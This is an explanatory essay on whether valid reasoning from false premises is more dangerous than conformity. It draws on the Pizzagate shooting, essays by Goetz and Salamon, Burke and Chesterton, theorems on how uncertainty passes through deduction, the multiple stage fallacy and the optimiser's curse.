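# Reasoning from False Assumptions Compared with Social Conformity: How Valid Chains of Reasoning Carry Error

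## What is the argument, and who has made it?

Reasoning from false assumptions means drawing consistent conclusions from an untrue starting point. Social conformity means believing or doing something because other people do. Both lead people into error, but writers from Edmund Burke in 1790 to contributors to LessWrong, an internet forum about improving human reasoning, have held that the consistent reasoner makes the worse mistakes, because someone who copies other people seldom strays far from what they already believe or do. The argument belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and to decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty.

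One American criminal case illustrates most parts of the argument. On the afternoon of 1 December 2016, Edgar Maddison Welch, a father from Salisbury, North Carolina, watched YouTube videos about "Pizzagate", a rumour that associates of Hillary Clinton were running a child sex-trafficking ring at Comet Ping Pong, a pizza restaurant in Washington. By the next day he was recruiting others. The *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2017), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, reproduces texts in which he talked of sacrificing "the lives of a few for the lives of many" and complained that the world was too afraid to act. On 4 December he drove to Washington with a loaded assault rifle, a revolver and a shotgun, walked into the restaurant while families were there, and fired the rifle into a locked closet that contained a computer. Nobody was hurt, which the sentencing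 judge attributed to "sheer luck", according to the same office's announcement, *North Carolina Man Sentenced to Four-Year Prison Term For Armed Assault*.

YouGov's *Belief in conspiracy theories depends largely on which side of the spectrum* reports a poll from later that month in which more than a third of American adults called the allegation probably or definitely true. Almost none of them did what Welch did. The Conversation's *Conspiracy theories are dangerous even if they don't affect behaviour* retells an example from the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, in which one believer left the restaurant a bad online review, repeated the rumour, and mentioned having brought the children along.

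Welch's texts contain the following argument. Traffickers are holding children at Comet. The authorities belong to the same corrupt system and will not free them. A person who can free such children when the authorities will not must do it, even if a few people die. Welch can free them by an armed raid and in no other way. Therefore Welch must raid Comet. Every sentence of the argument except the last is a *premise*, a statement that the reasoning starts from and does not establish. Logicians call an argument *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true, and *sound* if it is valid and all its premises are in fact true. Welch's argument is valid, but it is unsound because no children were being held at Comet.

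The premise about the raid was no better, and one of Welch's friends saw that. He told Welch that a camera would be better than a gun and that, even if the rumours were true, nobody could do anything without first doing some "recon". This friend reasoned better than Welch did, and anyone who uses the case as evidence against reasoning has to account for that. Another friend said they could take a "road trip" sometime but that he could not go anywhere right away, which is probably closer to how most people handle an alarming belief.

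Still, the people who stayed at home did not need to know more about the restaurant than Welch did. A *heuristic* is a simple decision rule that ignores part of the available information, such as "leave armed rescues to the police". *Conformity* is adopting a belief or practice because others hold it, whether the others are a majority, a tradition or trusted authorities. *Compartmentalisation* is holding a belief without drawing or acting on its consequences elsewhere, and the reviewer who took the children for pizza is an example. Conformity helped to keep nearly everyone from acting on the false belief, but it had also helped to supply that belief. In the YouGov poll, nearly half of Trump's supporters gave the rumour some credence, while 57 per cent of Clinton's voters called it definitely false, so people seem to have taken the premise largely from their own political side.

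### The modern version

Phil Goetz (2009), in *Reason as memetic immune disorder*, offered a theory of why most people do not act on such beliefs and why a few do. Cultures carry dangerous memes, meaning ideas that spread from person to person by copying. Over generations they also develop what he called antibodies, which are attitudes and practices that let people live with a dangerous idea without acting on it. Religious communities, for example, reach an unspoken consensus about which commandments a member may ignore. These antibodies are often "highly illogical", so a person who tries to remove inconsistencies from their beliefs may discard the antibody and keep the idea, since the idea is the part that everyone openly professes. Because two errors can offset each other, so that correcting only one makes behaviour worse, Goetz warned that "there is no guarantee that removing one false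 belief will improve your reasoning".

One of Goetz's examples is the writer A. J. Jacobs, who tried to keep every commandment in the Bible for a year and found many of them impossible, illegal or embarrassing. A third to half of Americans call the Bible the word of God, and hardly any of them are troubled by this. When Goetz was growing up, missionaries told stories about new converts who read the Bible without centuries of Christian habit around it. These converts refused to let women missionaries teach them, and decided that everyone in the village must confess all their sins against one another. One of the Dalai Lama's assistants had great difficulty understanding an audience's questions about what his doctrines implied outside their usual setting, which Goetz took for an extreme case of immunity. Goetz also used the theory to explain why adult converts are zealous and why many terrorists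 have a Western education.

These are anecdotes, some of them second-hand, and the first commenters under the essay had other explanations. One pointed out that conversion is voluntary, so converts select themselves for zeal before antibodies could have any effect. A fair test would need people who meet a doctrine without its surrounding culture and without having chosen it. Goetz should expect them to be zealous, but the commenter should not. Another reader blamed a failure to compartmentalise, in which people try to take everything they hear seriously, an explanation that doesn't require special antibodies.

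One of Goetz's own examples is the most awkward case for his theory. He wrote that Americans long professed that all people are equal, with blind spots so large that the belief did not even move them to free slaves or let women vote. By his definition, those blind spots were antibodies that worked against an idea most people now wish Americans had acted on sooner. So the habits he describes hold back action on beliefs generally, and the theory gives no reason why they would hold back ruinous beliefs more than good ones.

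A year later Anna Salamon (2010), in *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy*, took up the same worry and moved the emphasis from cultures to individuals. Her list of people whose theories made their actions worse includes most early Communists, friends so strict about literal truth that they would not click through the user agreement of a video game, and Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who became the Unabomber. What struck her about Kaczynski was that his beliefs were only "an ordinary amount of crazy". He was unusual in acting on them. A Christian who did the same might give away every possession and rejoice at the death of a child who seemed bound for heaven. Mostly people do nothing of the kind. They act from habit, emotion and copying and make up the reasons afterwards, so their bad abstract reasoning does them little harm. (Most of the essay then goes to remedies.)

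The two accounts make different predictions about new ideas. If antibodies belong to a particular culture, an idea new to that culture should be dangerous even to people of ordinary habits. If ordinary people do not act on their stated beliefs, a new idea should be about as harmless to them as an old one, and the danger comes from the rare person who acts on theory.

Part of Salamon's diagnosis has scholarly support. Cognitive scientists distinguish intuitive beliefs, which guide behaviour closely, from reflective beliefs, which have less influence on what people do. In *Do Cultural Misbeliefs Cause Costly Behavior?*, Mercier and Altay (2022) argue that people hold most widespread false beliefs reflectively and that such beliefs rarely cause costly behaviour directly. But they also observe that different cultures use different false beliefs to justify similar behaviour, which suggests that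 the behaviour comes first. This counts against the other part of the diagnosis, because a man who was already going to fight and then adopts a theology to justify it has not reasoned himself into a war.

Several of Salamon's first readers raised similar objections. One thought her examples showed people putting ideals above personal gain, which has more to do with values than with reasoning. Another suspected that religious wars are mostly fought over territorial, ethnic and economic interests. Her list also includes people who go to great lengths to keep kosher, but they don't seem to belong on it, since they usually do this alongside others who keep kosher too.

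A later post on the same forum argued that people who just follow what others do are less likely to do something radical and dangerous because of an error in their explicit reasoning. It also argued that the more prone people are to such errors, the more they gain from a conformist instinct. The post's author wanted clever people to take ideas more seriously, but not to suppress the instinct before they had some other defence. A commenter offered handwashing as a counterexample, since someone in charge of a hospital who believes in it against the consensus can order it, watch the death rate fall, and carry on. The author agreed, and narrowed the warning to actions that affect the whole world and are opposed by many people one considers rational.

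### Older versions

John Locke, in *Of the Conduct of the Understanding* (1706), described people who "sincerely follow reason" but reach wrong conclusions because they see only one side of a matter. He thought everyone had this defect. His remedy was to talk with other people, even those less able than oneself, and it did not appeal to custom.

Edmund Burke brought custom into the argument in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He was afraid to let men live "each on his own private stock of reason", because he suspected that the stock in each man was small. Individuals would do better, he thought, to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". This is something like a statistical argument, which weighs many people's trials over many years against a single person's. It works only if the trials differed from one another and people dropped the failures. Burke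 does not seem to have looked hard for failures, since he reports approvingly that philosophers who search old prejudices for latent wisdom seldom fail to find it.

G. K. Chesterton's *Orthodoxy* (1908) comes closest to the modern version. Chesterton describes the madman as "the man who has lost everything except his reason". A man who believes in a conspiracy against him can explain every fact, including the denials, since conspirators would deny it. He lacks humour, charity and "the dumb certainties of experience", which play roughly the same role as the antibodies. Chesterton also claimed, without giving figures, that mathematicians go mad and creative artists very seldom do.

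In his 1947 essay *Rationalism in Politics*, Michael Oakeshott criticized the politician who is guided by an ideology instead of by tradition or habit, whom he called the Rationalist. He separated technical knowledge, which people can formulate in rules, from practical knowledge, which they gain through experience; Philosophy Now's *Rationalism in Politics by Michael Oakeshott* briefly explains the distinction. In a passage that circulates separately as *Rationalism in Education*, he wrote that the Rationalist's schooling covers only "the half of knowledge which can be learnt from books". His complaint differs from Burke's in that the Rationalist's stated premises may all be true and still leave out the practical knowledge that nobody can state. The objection doesn't count against logic itself, because the error is in a further, usually unspoken premise that the written half is enough to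 act on.

### Three claims and a measure of danger

All these writers treat as one three claims that could be true or false separately. The *transmission claim* is that a valid chain of reasoning passes on the error in its premises and may enlarge it. Logic and probability theory can settle most of this claim. The *departure claim* is that people who reason explicitly act further from common practice than people who do not. This is a claim about human behaviour, and Mercier and Altay give some reasons to doubt it. The *filtering claim* is that conformity and heuristics remove error, or at least stop people from acting on it. Pizzagate is evidence both for and against this claim, since copying spread the rumour but probably also kept most believers from acting on it.

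Someone who accepts transmission but rejects departure will expect reasoners to reach strange conclusions and still live like everybody else. Transmission and departure together support the claim that reasoning is risky, but without filtering they don't show that conformity is safer.

"More dangerous" needs a meaning as well. Let the danger of a way of deciding be

danger = p × d × u

where p is the chance of being wrong, d is the size of the resulting departure from normal practice, and u is the difficulty of undoing it. Neither d nor u has a natural unit, so the formula is good only for comparisons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conformist is wrong 40 per cent of the time and that d and u are both 1, which gives a danger of 0.4. A careful reasoner is wrong only 10 per cent of the time, but the mistakes go twenty times as far and are twice as hard to undo, so the danger is 0.1 ×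 20 × 2 = 4. The reasoner errs a quarter as often and is ten times as dangerous. To draw level, the reasoner would have to be wrong no more than one time in a hundred.

The hospital does well under the formula. If the theory behind handwashing were false, the staff would have wasted some soap and time, and they could have stopped at any point. Welch does badly on all three factors. The court set restitution for the property damage at $5,744, but some of the people in the restaurant were still in counselling six months later, and had someone behind the closet door been killed, nothing could have undone that death.

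"Normal practice" has to mean what people did before the belief spread. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier describes how some Xhosa in South Africa came to believe that killing their cattle and burning their crops would raise a ghost army against the British. They destroyed their herds and fields, no army came, and people died. If normal practice meant whatever most people were doing at the time, the last family to slaughter its animals would not count as departing from it. When compared with what people did before the belief spread, those who follow a crowd can score as high as any lone theorist.

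A fixed baseline still favours the conformist in one respect. A man who kept slaves because his neighbours did would score zero because he followed custom, while an abolitionist departed far from it. A low score therefore means only that someone added little new error to existing practice, and the harm in that practice must be accounted for separately.

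## How does an error in a premise pass through a valid chain of reasoning?

A valid argument with a false premise can have either a true or a false conclusion, so the transmission claim, that valid reasoning passes on the error in its premises and may enlarge it, does not always hold. Someone who believes that whales are fish can reason that all fish are animals, so whales are animals, which is true. The same person can also reason that all fish have gills, so whales have gills, which is false. Both arguments are valid, and the only false premise in each is that whales are fish.

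A valid argument can therefore reach a true conclusion from a false premise, but mostly when the conclusion was likely to be true anyway. Whales are animals even though they are not fish. Welch's conclusion had no support other than the false premise about the children.

### The principle of explosion

Any statement can be derived from a contradiction, a result logicians call the principle of explosion. People who warn against long arguments sometimes wrongly extend this to all false assumptions. Suppose someone accepts both that it is raining and that it is not raining. If it is raining, then it is raining or the moon is cheese, because an "or" statement is true whenever either half is. But it is not raining, so the moon is cheese. The same steps would prove any other sentence.

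Far fewer conclusions follow from a false assumption that is not contradictory than from a contradictory one. For example, the premise that whales are fish does not imply that the moon is made of cheese. We can describe, without contradiction, a world in which whales are fish and the moon is rock. In that world the premise is true and the conclusion is false, so no valid argument leads from one to the other.

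The mistaken idea that anything follows from a false premise is probably popular because it is right about arithmetic. Someone who adds 1 = 2 to the ordinary rules can subtract 1 from both sides to get 0 = 1, then multiply both sides by any number to show that the number equals 0. But the ordinary rules already prove that 1 and 2 differ, so adding 1 = 2 creates a contradiction. Logic textbooks may add to the confusion, since they count "if whales are fish, the moon is cheese" as true just because whales are not fish. To conclude that the moon is cheese, a person must also assert that whales are fish, which denies the only reason for accepting the "if" sentence.

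Outside mathematics, a false belief usually leads to contradiction only when combined with something true that the person also believes. If a man is sure that a restaurant holds captive children, then searches it and finds none, he has contradictory beliefs. Under classical logic, he could infer anything from them. In practice, he gives up one of the beliefs or avoids thinking about both at once.

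### How much uncertainty reaches the conclusion

Most of the time nobody knows whether a premise is true, and the best anyone can do is to give it a probability. The *uncertainty* of a statement is the probability that it is false, so a premise with a probability of 0.95 has an uncertainty of 0.05. Two Berkeley logicians, Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, start from a theorem that sets a limit on how much of this can reach the conclusion:

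u(conclusion) ≤ u(premise 1) + u(premise 2) + … + u(premise n)

The uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. The proof is short. Because the argument is valid, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, so the conclusion's uncertainty is no greater than the probability that at least one premise is false. That probability in turn cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, since the sum counts every case in which some premise fails at least once and counts the cases in which several fail more than once. (The result is older than the paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits it to the philosopher Patrick Suppes in 1966.)

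In *The Logic of Uncertainty*, the philosopher Dorothy Edgington (1995) uses a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8 to illustrate how uncertainties add up. Laid lengthwise in the box, the matches must overlap by at least 0.7. In the same way, if two statements have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the probability that both are true is at least 0.7. The probability that at least one is false is therefore at most 0.3, the sum of their uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.2.

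She also uses two cases to show what a reasoner gains from validity. If it is 90 per cent likely that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80 per cent likely that John will get a higher mark than Sue, then it must be at least 70 per cent likely that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. The inference is valid, and each valid step can lower the probability by only a limited amount. Now suppose the same figures apply to Mary beating John at tennis and John beating Sue. A person could consistently give Mary no chance of beating Sue, because it is possible for Mary to beat John, John to beat Sue, and Sue to beat Mary. This inference is invalid, so all the probability can be lost in one step.

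Small uncertainties in the premises can add up, though. If an argument needs ten premises, each with a probability of 0.95, their uncertainties sum to 0.5, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.5. If the premises are also independent, meaning that the truth of one has no bearing on the truth of another, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 0.60.

| Premises, each with probability 0.95 | Lowest possible probability that all hold | Probability that all hold if independent |
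|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.13 |

With twenty or more premises, the theorem guarantees nothing. In general, if each premise has uncertainty e, the guarantee disappears at 1/e premises. Adams and Levine also give a partial converse, which is that when the argument needs every premise, some pattern of probabilities makes the conclusion's uncertainty equal the full sum. This pattern is strange because no two premises can be false together, so anyone who discovered that one was false could be certain of all the others. At the opposite extreme, the ten premises are either all true or all false, and the probability that they are all true is 0.95. Wallmann and Kleiter's *Degradation in Probability Logic* gives the general range, which is 0.5 to 0.95 in this example, and shows how it widens as premises are added.

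These figures are the probability that all the premises are true. The conclusion can be more likely than that, because it may be true for some other reason. If an argument is sound with probability 0.60, and its conclusion would still have an even chance of being true if the argument were unsound, the conclusion has a probability of 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.80. If the conclusion would almost certainly be false were the argument unsound, its probability is only about 0.60. So a long chain is a worse basis for an outlandish conclusion than for an ordinary one, even when the premises are equally good.

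Contradictory premises are also less alarming in this setting. They entail a plain falsehood, which has uncertainty 1, so by the theorem their uncertainties must sum to at least 1. For example, two statements that contradict each other cannot both have a probability of 0.95. Anyone who adds up the uncertainties will see that the total has reached 1 and that the premises no longer guarantee anything.

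The theorem does not help someone who starts with the wrong probabilities. Welch's argument had four premises. If he had given each a probability of 0.9, he could have correctly calculated that his conclusion was at least 60 per cent likely. The error would have been in the 0.9 he gave the rumour, and no rule for calculating the conclusion's probability from the premises' probabilities could have removed it.

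### Chains and cables

In 1868 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote that philosophers should not reason in "a chain which is no stronger than its weakest link". He wanted reasoning to be like a cable, in which many slender fibres share the load. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) and *From the Chain to the Cable* (Haack) both begin with this passage. A chain of reasoning can be even weaker than its weakest link. If it depends on ten independent premises, each with a 0.95 probability of being true, there is only about a 60 per cent chance that all ten are true.

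Suppose a person has three chains of reasoning that lead to the same conclusion, each sound with a probability of 0.60. If the chains are independent, all three fail with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. At least one is therefore sound with a probability of about 0.94, which is about the probability that a single premise from the original list is true.

The benefit of having several chains depends largely on whether they are independent. If three chains always failed together, they would be no better than one. Partial overlap is more common. Suppose that all three chains rest on the same premise, which has a 0.7 probability of being true. Whenever that premise is false, all three fail, so the chance of total failure is at least 0.30, however many more chains someone builds on the same premise. A person who read about Pizzagate on twenty websites that had copied the rumour from one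 another had, in effect, only one source.

Even without assuming that errors are independent, the maximum uncertainty of a conclusion is lower if it can still hold when one premise is false. Adams and Levine consider three premises, each with an uncertainty of 0.1, and the conclusion that at least two of them are true. The average number of false premises is 0.3. Since the conclusion fails only when two or more are false, its uncertainty is at most half of that, or 0.15. The conclusion that all three are true can have an uncertainty as high as 0.3. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty that at least two are true drops to 0.028.

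The same reasoning applies to a telephone survey in which 1,000 people all report that they are Democrats and each report has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. The conclusion that all 1,000 are Democrats has no guarantee, because the uncertainties sum to 20. The conclusion that more than 900 are Democrats has an uncertainty of at most 0.2, because it fails only if 100 or more reports are wrong, and the average number wrong is 20. People who reason from a large body of shaky information routinely make their conclusions safer by weakening them a little, without using any theory, as when they say "about 600" for a count of 629.

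More of the benefit comes from independence than one might expect. In another example from Adams and Levine, someone receives 45 reports, one for each pair among ten things, and every report is that the two are the same thing. Each report has an uncertainty of 0.1. By logic alone, the conclusion that all ten are the same can have an uncertainty as high as 0.5. If the reports are independent and every possible grouping of the ten things was equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty is at most 0.02, even when each report is right only two times in three. Adams and Levine call such arguments "deceptively deductive". The arguments are valid, but they are convincing because of a factual assumption about how the errors arise, and that assumption could be false.

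Premises that the conclusion does not need should not count against a long argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with four premises, whose uncertainties are 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11. Adding them gives an upper limit of 9/11 on the conclusion's uncertainty. But the premise with 4/11 is irrelevant, and either one of the two premises with 2/11 is enough. A refined version of the theorem weights each premise by how essential it is, which lowers the limit to 3/11.

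### How accumulation becomes amplification

Uncertainty accumulates in valid reasoning, but the conclusion's uncertainty never exceeds the sum of the premises' uncertainties. This supports only the weaker half of the transmission claim. An error grows only if the reasoner adds something to the logic, which people commonly do in several ways.

One is to treat each probable step as certain. Suppose someone's policy is to accept any statement that is at least 95 per cent likely and then to regard the matter as settled. At each of ten steps the new premise passes the test, so the person arrives at the end fully convinced of a conclusion that deserves a confidence of about 0.60. The classic demonstration is the lottery paradox. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, the policy leads to the belief that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on, and hence to the belief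 that no ticket will win. As Edgington points out, the rule "if you believe one thing and believe another, believe both" is nearly harmless when a person uses it once. The damage comes from repetition, and someone who sorts statements only into believed and not believed has no way to see it coming. (A language model that writes out its reasoning can run into similar trouble when it builds on a faulty earlier step.)

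A person can also use one premise many times. The theorem counts each premise once, however often it appears, so using the same premise in a hundred arguments doesn't make a person more likely to be wrong about it. But if the premise is false, all hundred arguments lose its support. Suppose two people each hold a hundred beliefs. The first rests each belief on a different premise with a 5 per cent chance of being false, and will almost certainly have a few unsupported beliefs, probably about five. The second rests all hundred on a single premise with the same chance of being false, and so has a 95 per cent chance of having no unsupported beliefs and a 5 per cent chance of having a hundred. On average, the two have the same number of unsupported beliefs. In terms of the danger formula, p × d × u, the second person has kept p low and made d very large. Chesterton's madman, with his single conspiracy,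 is an extreme case.

Arithmetic can also make an error larger. If an estimate is the product of ten factors and each is 10 per cent too high, the result is about 2.6 times too high. A forecaster who assumes growth of 3 per cent a year when the true rate is 2 per cent will be off by about 1 per cent after one year and by a factor of about 2.7 after a century. The theorem does not limit this error because it concerns only whether statements are true or false. "Growth is 3 per cent" is false in this example, although the forecaster thinks of it as nearly true. Validity preserves truth, but a valid argument from a nearly true premise can still reach a conclusion that is far from true.

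### A ten-step estimate

The economist Robin Hanson published an estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, which shows how much can depend on a single step. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later technology will revive them. Hanson listed ten conditions for success, including that civilisation survives and keeps advancing, that the cryonics organisation keeps the body frozen continuously, and that brain science produces working models of the relevant cells. He gave the brain science condition a probability of 50 per cent and each of the other nine 80 per cent. The product is about 6.7 per cent, or one chance in fifteen.

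He then calculated that a 5 per cent chance of revival is worth $125,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, values a year of life at twice that, discounts future years at 2 per cent, and only half identifies with the revived person. That was about the price of the most expensive cryonics available, so by his calculation signing up was reasonable.

*Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, an essay from the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses Hanson's list as its model of "sequence thinking", in which a person makes a decision by following one chain of best guesses. It points out that if even one of the ten steps should have had a probability of, say, 1 in 100,000, the calculation is completely off. Replacing one of the 80 per cent estimates with that figure lowers the chance of revival from one in fifteen to less than one in a million, even if the other nine steps are right. By Hanson's method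 of valuation, the $125,000 prospect is then worth about two dollars. A condition missing from the list would have the same effect.

Readers can't tell from the list whether it contains such a step. One of Hanson's readers thought that it did. He gave brain science a 0.1 per cent chance and several other steps 5 or 10 per cent, and got about one in seven million, which he misread as one in a billion. Jeff Kaufman, another writer who tried the exercise, split the question into more than twenty stages and in one version got odds of about one in 450. Even someone who agreed with Hanson that every step lay between 50 and 80 per cent could get anything from about one in a thousand to about one in nine. When people's answers differ this much, they depend almost entirely on the guesses being multiplied.

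GiveWell expects the mistakes to run mostly in one direction. People considering an unusual plan tend to leave out conditions and overrate the rest, so correcting their errors would usually bring them back towards normal behaviour. If so, that is a reason to distrust chains of reasoning that end by recommending something strange.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, argued in effect that multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps often gives too low a result. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave each a probability of 50 per cent, for an overall chance of about 2 per cent. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the remaining two, while the prediction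 markets' estimate was 74 per cent. Trump went on to win the nomination.

Yudkowsky called this way of reaching a low number the multiple stage fallacy and traced it to three mistakes. People estimate the probability of each stage from how things look now, when they should assume that all the earlier stages have gone well. A candidate who has won four stages is stronger than he looked at the start, and it is hard to imagine in advance how surprising those wins would be. People also forget that some of the listed stages may be unnecessary because there may be other routes to the same result. Finally, they prefer middling probabilities and are rarely comfortable saying 98 per cent, so anyone who wants to make an event look improbable can list more stages and multiply their probabilities.

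Yudkowsky also criticized Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, calling it an egregious example. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities assumed success at the earlier stages, that he had looked for alternative routes and found them much less likely, and that he would be delighted if cryonics worked. He also wanted to see more cases of people using the method before anyone called it a fallacy. One commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a large forecasting tournament, had used it all the time. Another agreed with Yudkowsky on one point. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3 per cent chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, the commenter argued, something surprising must have happened, perhaps that cryonics had become popular, and nearly all the later estimates ought to change.

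Kaufman had the stronger argument about the name, because multiplying probabilities is a correct way to find the chance that several things all happen, provided that each probability takes the earlier events as given, and using a correct equation is not a fallacy. But Yudkowsky's complaint about middling numbers is a serious objection to dismissing arguments because they are long. The number of premises in an argument depends partly on how finely someone divides it. If someone splits a premise with an uncertainty of 0.05 into five parts, each part should have an uncertainty of about 0.01, and the total will hardly change. A critic who assigns 0.05 to each part because that sounds modest makes the argument look much worse without finding anything wrong with it.

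Arguments in parallel can be abused in the opposite way, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* discusses. Ten independent routes to a conclusion, each with a modest-sounding probability of 10 per cent, make it about 65 per cent likely, so someone who wants to believe the conclusion can make it seem more likely by thinking of more routes.

GiveWell and Yudkowsky worried about different numbers. Hanson's estimate would be far too high if it missed one very unlikely step, and too low if several of his 80 per cent probabilities should have been 98 per cent. Only someone who knows about freezing, brains and the finances of cryonics companies can tell which is the case.

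### Using a conclusion to test the premises

A valid argument works equally well in reverse, from conclusion to premises. The pattern "if A then B; A; therefore B" is called *modus ponens*. Its counterpart, *modus tollens*, is "if A then B; B is false; therefore A is false". Someone who meets a valid argument for an absurd conclusion can reject the conclusion and infer that a premise is false. The best-known example is G. E. Moore's answer to philosophers who argue that nobody can know whether an external world exists. Moore was surer that he had a hand than of any premise in their arguments, so he rejected the premises. *One Man's Modus Ponens* collects dozens of such reversals and takes its title from the saying that one man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens.

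The theorem about uncertainties makes the move precise. The conclusion's uncertainty cannot exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties, so a very uncertain conclusion requires uncertain premises. Suppose Welch was 99 per cent sure, both before and after he heard the Pizzagate rumour, that he ought not to fire a rifle in a restaurant full of families. Then the uncertainties of his four premises had to sum to at least 0.99, so at least one premise had a probability of about 0.75 or less. He could have worked this out at home in North Carolina without knowing anything about the restaurant. A person who compartmentalises a belief loses this chance to find out that it is false.

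An absurd conclusion is better evidence of a false premise when the argument is short. If the absurd conclusion had depended on a hundred premises, Welch could have satisfied the theorem by giving each of them a probability of 0.99 and gone on believing every one. A single hypothesis with many consequences is easier to refute, because one false consequence is enough. Wallmann and Kleiter found a related effect in several common patterns of inference. In all of them except modus tollens, adding enough uncertain premises eventually means that the conclusion's probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

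The reversal does not show which premise is wrong. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that if the chance of a universe suitable for life was below one in a billion billion, even atheists should think it more likely that God exists than that the universe was a coincidence, because the probability of God cannot be that low. The critic William Flesch replied that it was far more likely still that the cosmologists had made a mistake. Both men could accept that the coincidence was incredible, but they disagreed about which assumption to reject to avoid it.

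It is also not always clear whether a conclusion is absurd. The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives an example in which someone supposes that x² = 2 has a solution that is a fraction, and deduces that some whole number is both even and odd. Someone else supposes that x² = −1 has a solution, and deduces that some number is neither positive, negative nor zero. Mathematicians reject the fraction because a number both even and odd would contradict the rest of arithmetic. They keep the other number, which they call i. It conflicted only with the habitual assumption that every number must have a place on a line, but people who made that assumption could find the two results equally ridiculous.

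Someone determined enough can use modus tollens to protect any belief. As a warning, the essay quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel on Alvin Plantinga's view that a Christian who believes in the resurrection by faith need not give up that belief because of general biological evidence. Plantinga compares the believer to a man who, no matter how strong the evidence against him, remembers that he did not commit a crime. Nagel adds that Plantinga seems to extend the same permission to people who take the biblical chronology of creation literally and dismiss contrary evidence as misleading.

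The method is therefore only as good as a person's sense of what is absurd, and people get much of that sense from those around them. In Welch's case, ordinary opinion about shooting in restaurants would have exposed a false premise. An American slaveholder in 1780 who said that all people are equal could have reasoned that he must free his slaves, found this conclusion as absurd as his neighbours did, and wrongly decided that people were not equal.

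## When does the best decision under a wrong model do worse than a simple rule?

Someone who draws one conclusion from several premises can add up the premises' uncertainties to get an upper limit on the conclusion's uncertainty. But people usually reason in order to choose something, and choosing among many options adds another source of error. A *model* is the set of assumptions about how the world works from which a person calculates a decision or a prediction, and to optimise is to pick the option that scores best under the model. Some of the best scores will be mistakes, because an option that the model overvalues is more likely to come out on top.

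### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest case, an analyst compares three options whose true values are all zero. Each estimate is correct on average, with an independent random error that has a standard deviation of 1. But an analyst who always picks the option with the highest estimate will expect 0.85 on average and get zero. The average disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options, 1.54 with ten and about 2.04 with thirty.

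Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that disappointment can never be negative on average, whatever the shape of the errors, provided that each estimate is right on average. Call the option with the highest estimate "chosen" and the option with the highest true value "best". Then

estimate(chosen) − value(chosen) ≥ estimate(chosen) − value(best) ≥ estimate(best) − value(best)

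The first step holds because no option is worth more than the best one, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than the chosen one. The last quantity averages zero, so the disappointment, the first quantity, averages zero or more.

The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. If the three are worth −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average. If they are worth −3, 0 and 3, the average overestimate is only 0.07. The original paper understated the first overestimate as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler's *Correction to The Optimizer's Curse* (2007) traced to an error in their simulation.

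When all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, and the only harm from an inflated estimate is that the chooser expects too much. The choice itself suffers when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a charity can fund either a familiar programme that it knows is worth 10 or one of ten novel schemes. Each novel scheme is really worth 8, and the charity's estimates of them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the ten estimates will average 8 + 1.54 × 5 = 15.7, and at least one will exceed 10 about 98 per cent of the time. So the charity nearly always funds a novel scheme, expects about 16 and gets 8. If it had ignored its estimates and funded the familiar programme, it would have got 10.

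If the charity had considered only one novel scheme, it would have made this mistake about a third of the time. Considering more schemes made its decisions worse, even though each estimate was as good as before. This gives a statistical reason for GiveWell's view that correcting the errors in an unusual plan usually brings people back towards normal behaviour.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with prior beliefs. If the charity knows that the true values of such schemes vary around 8 with a standard deviation of 2.5, then an estimate with a standard error of 5 should get a weight of 2.5² / (2.5² + 5²) = 0.2. A scheme estimated at 16 is then worth 8 + 0.2 × (16 − 8) = 9.6, so the charity keeps its familiar programme. If the prior beliefs are right, this removes the curse. Ben-Haim asks where those beliefs would come from, which is a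 fair question because the 8 and the 2.5 are further premises that could be false.

Even when a model fits past data very well, optimisation can exploit its remaining prediction errors, as *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out for decision rules that a computer learns from such data. The paper proposes looking for rules that have both a high estimated value and strong evidence that they improve on the practice that produced the data, which puts rules with high estimates but weak evidence at a disadvantage.

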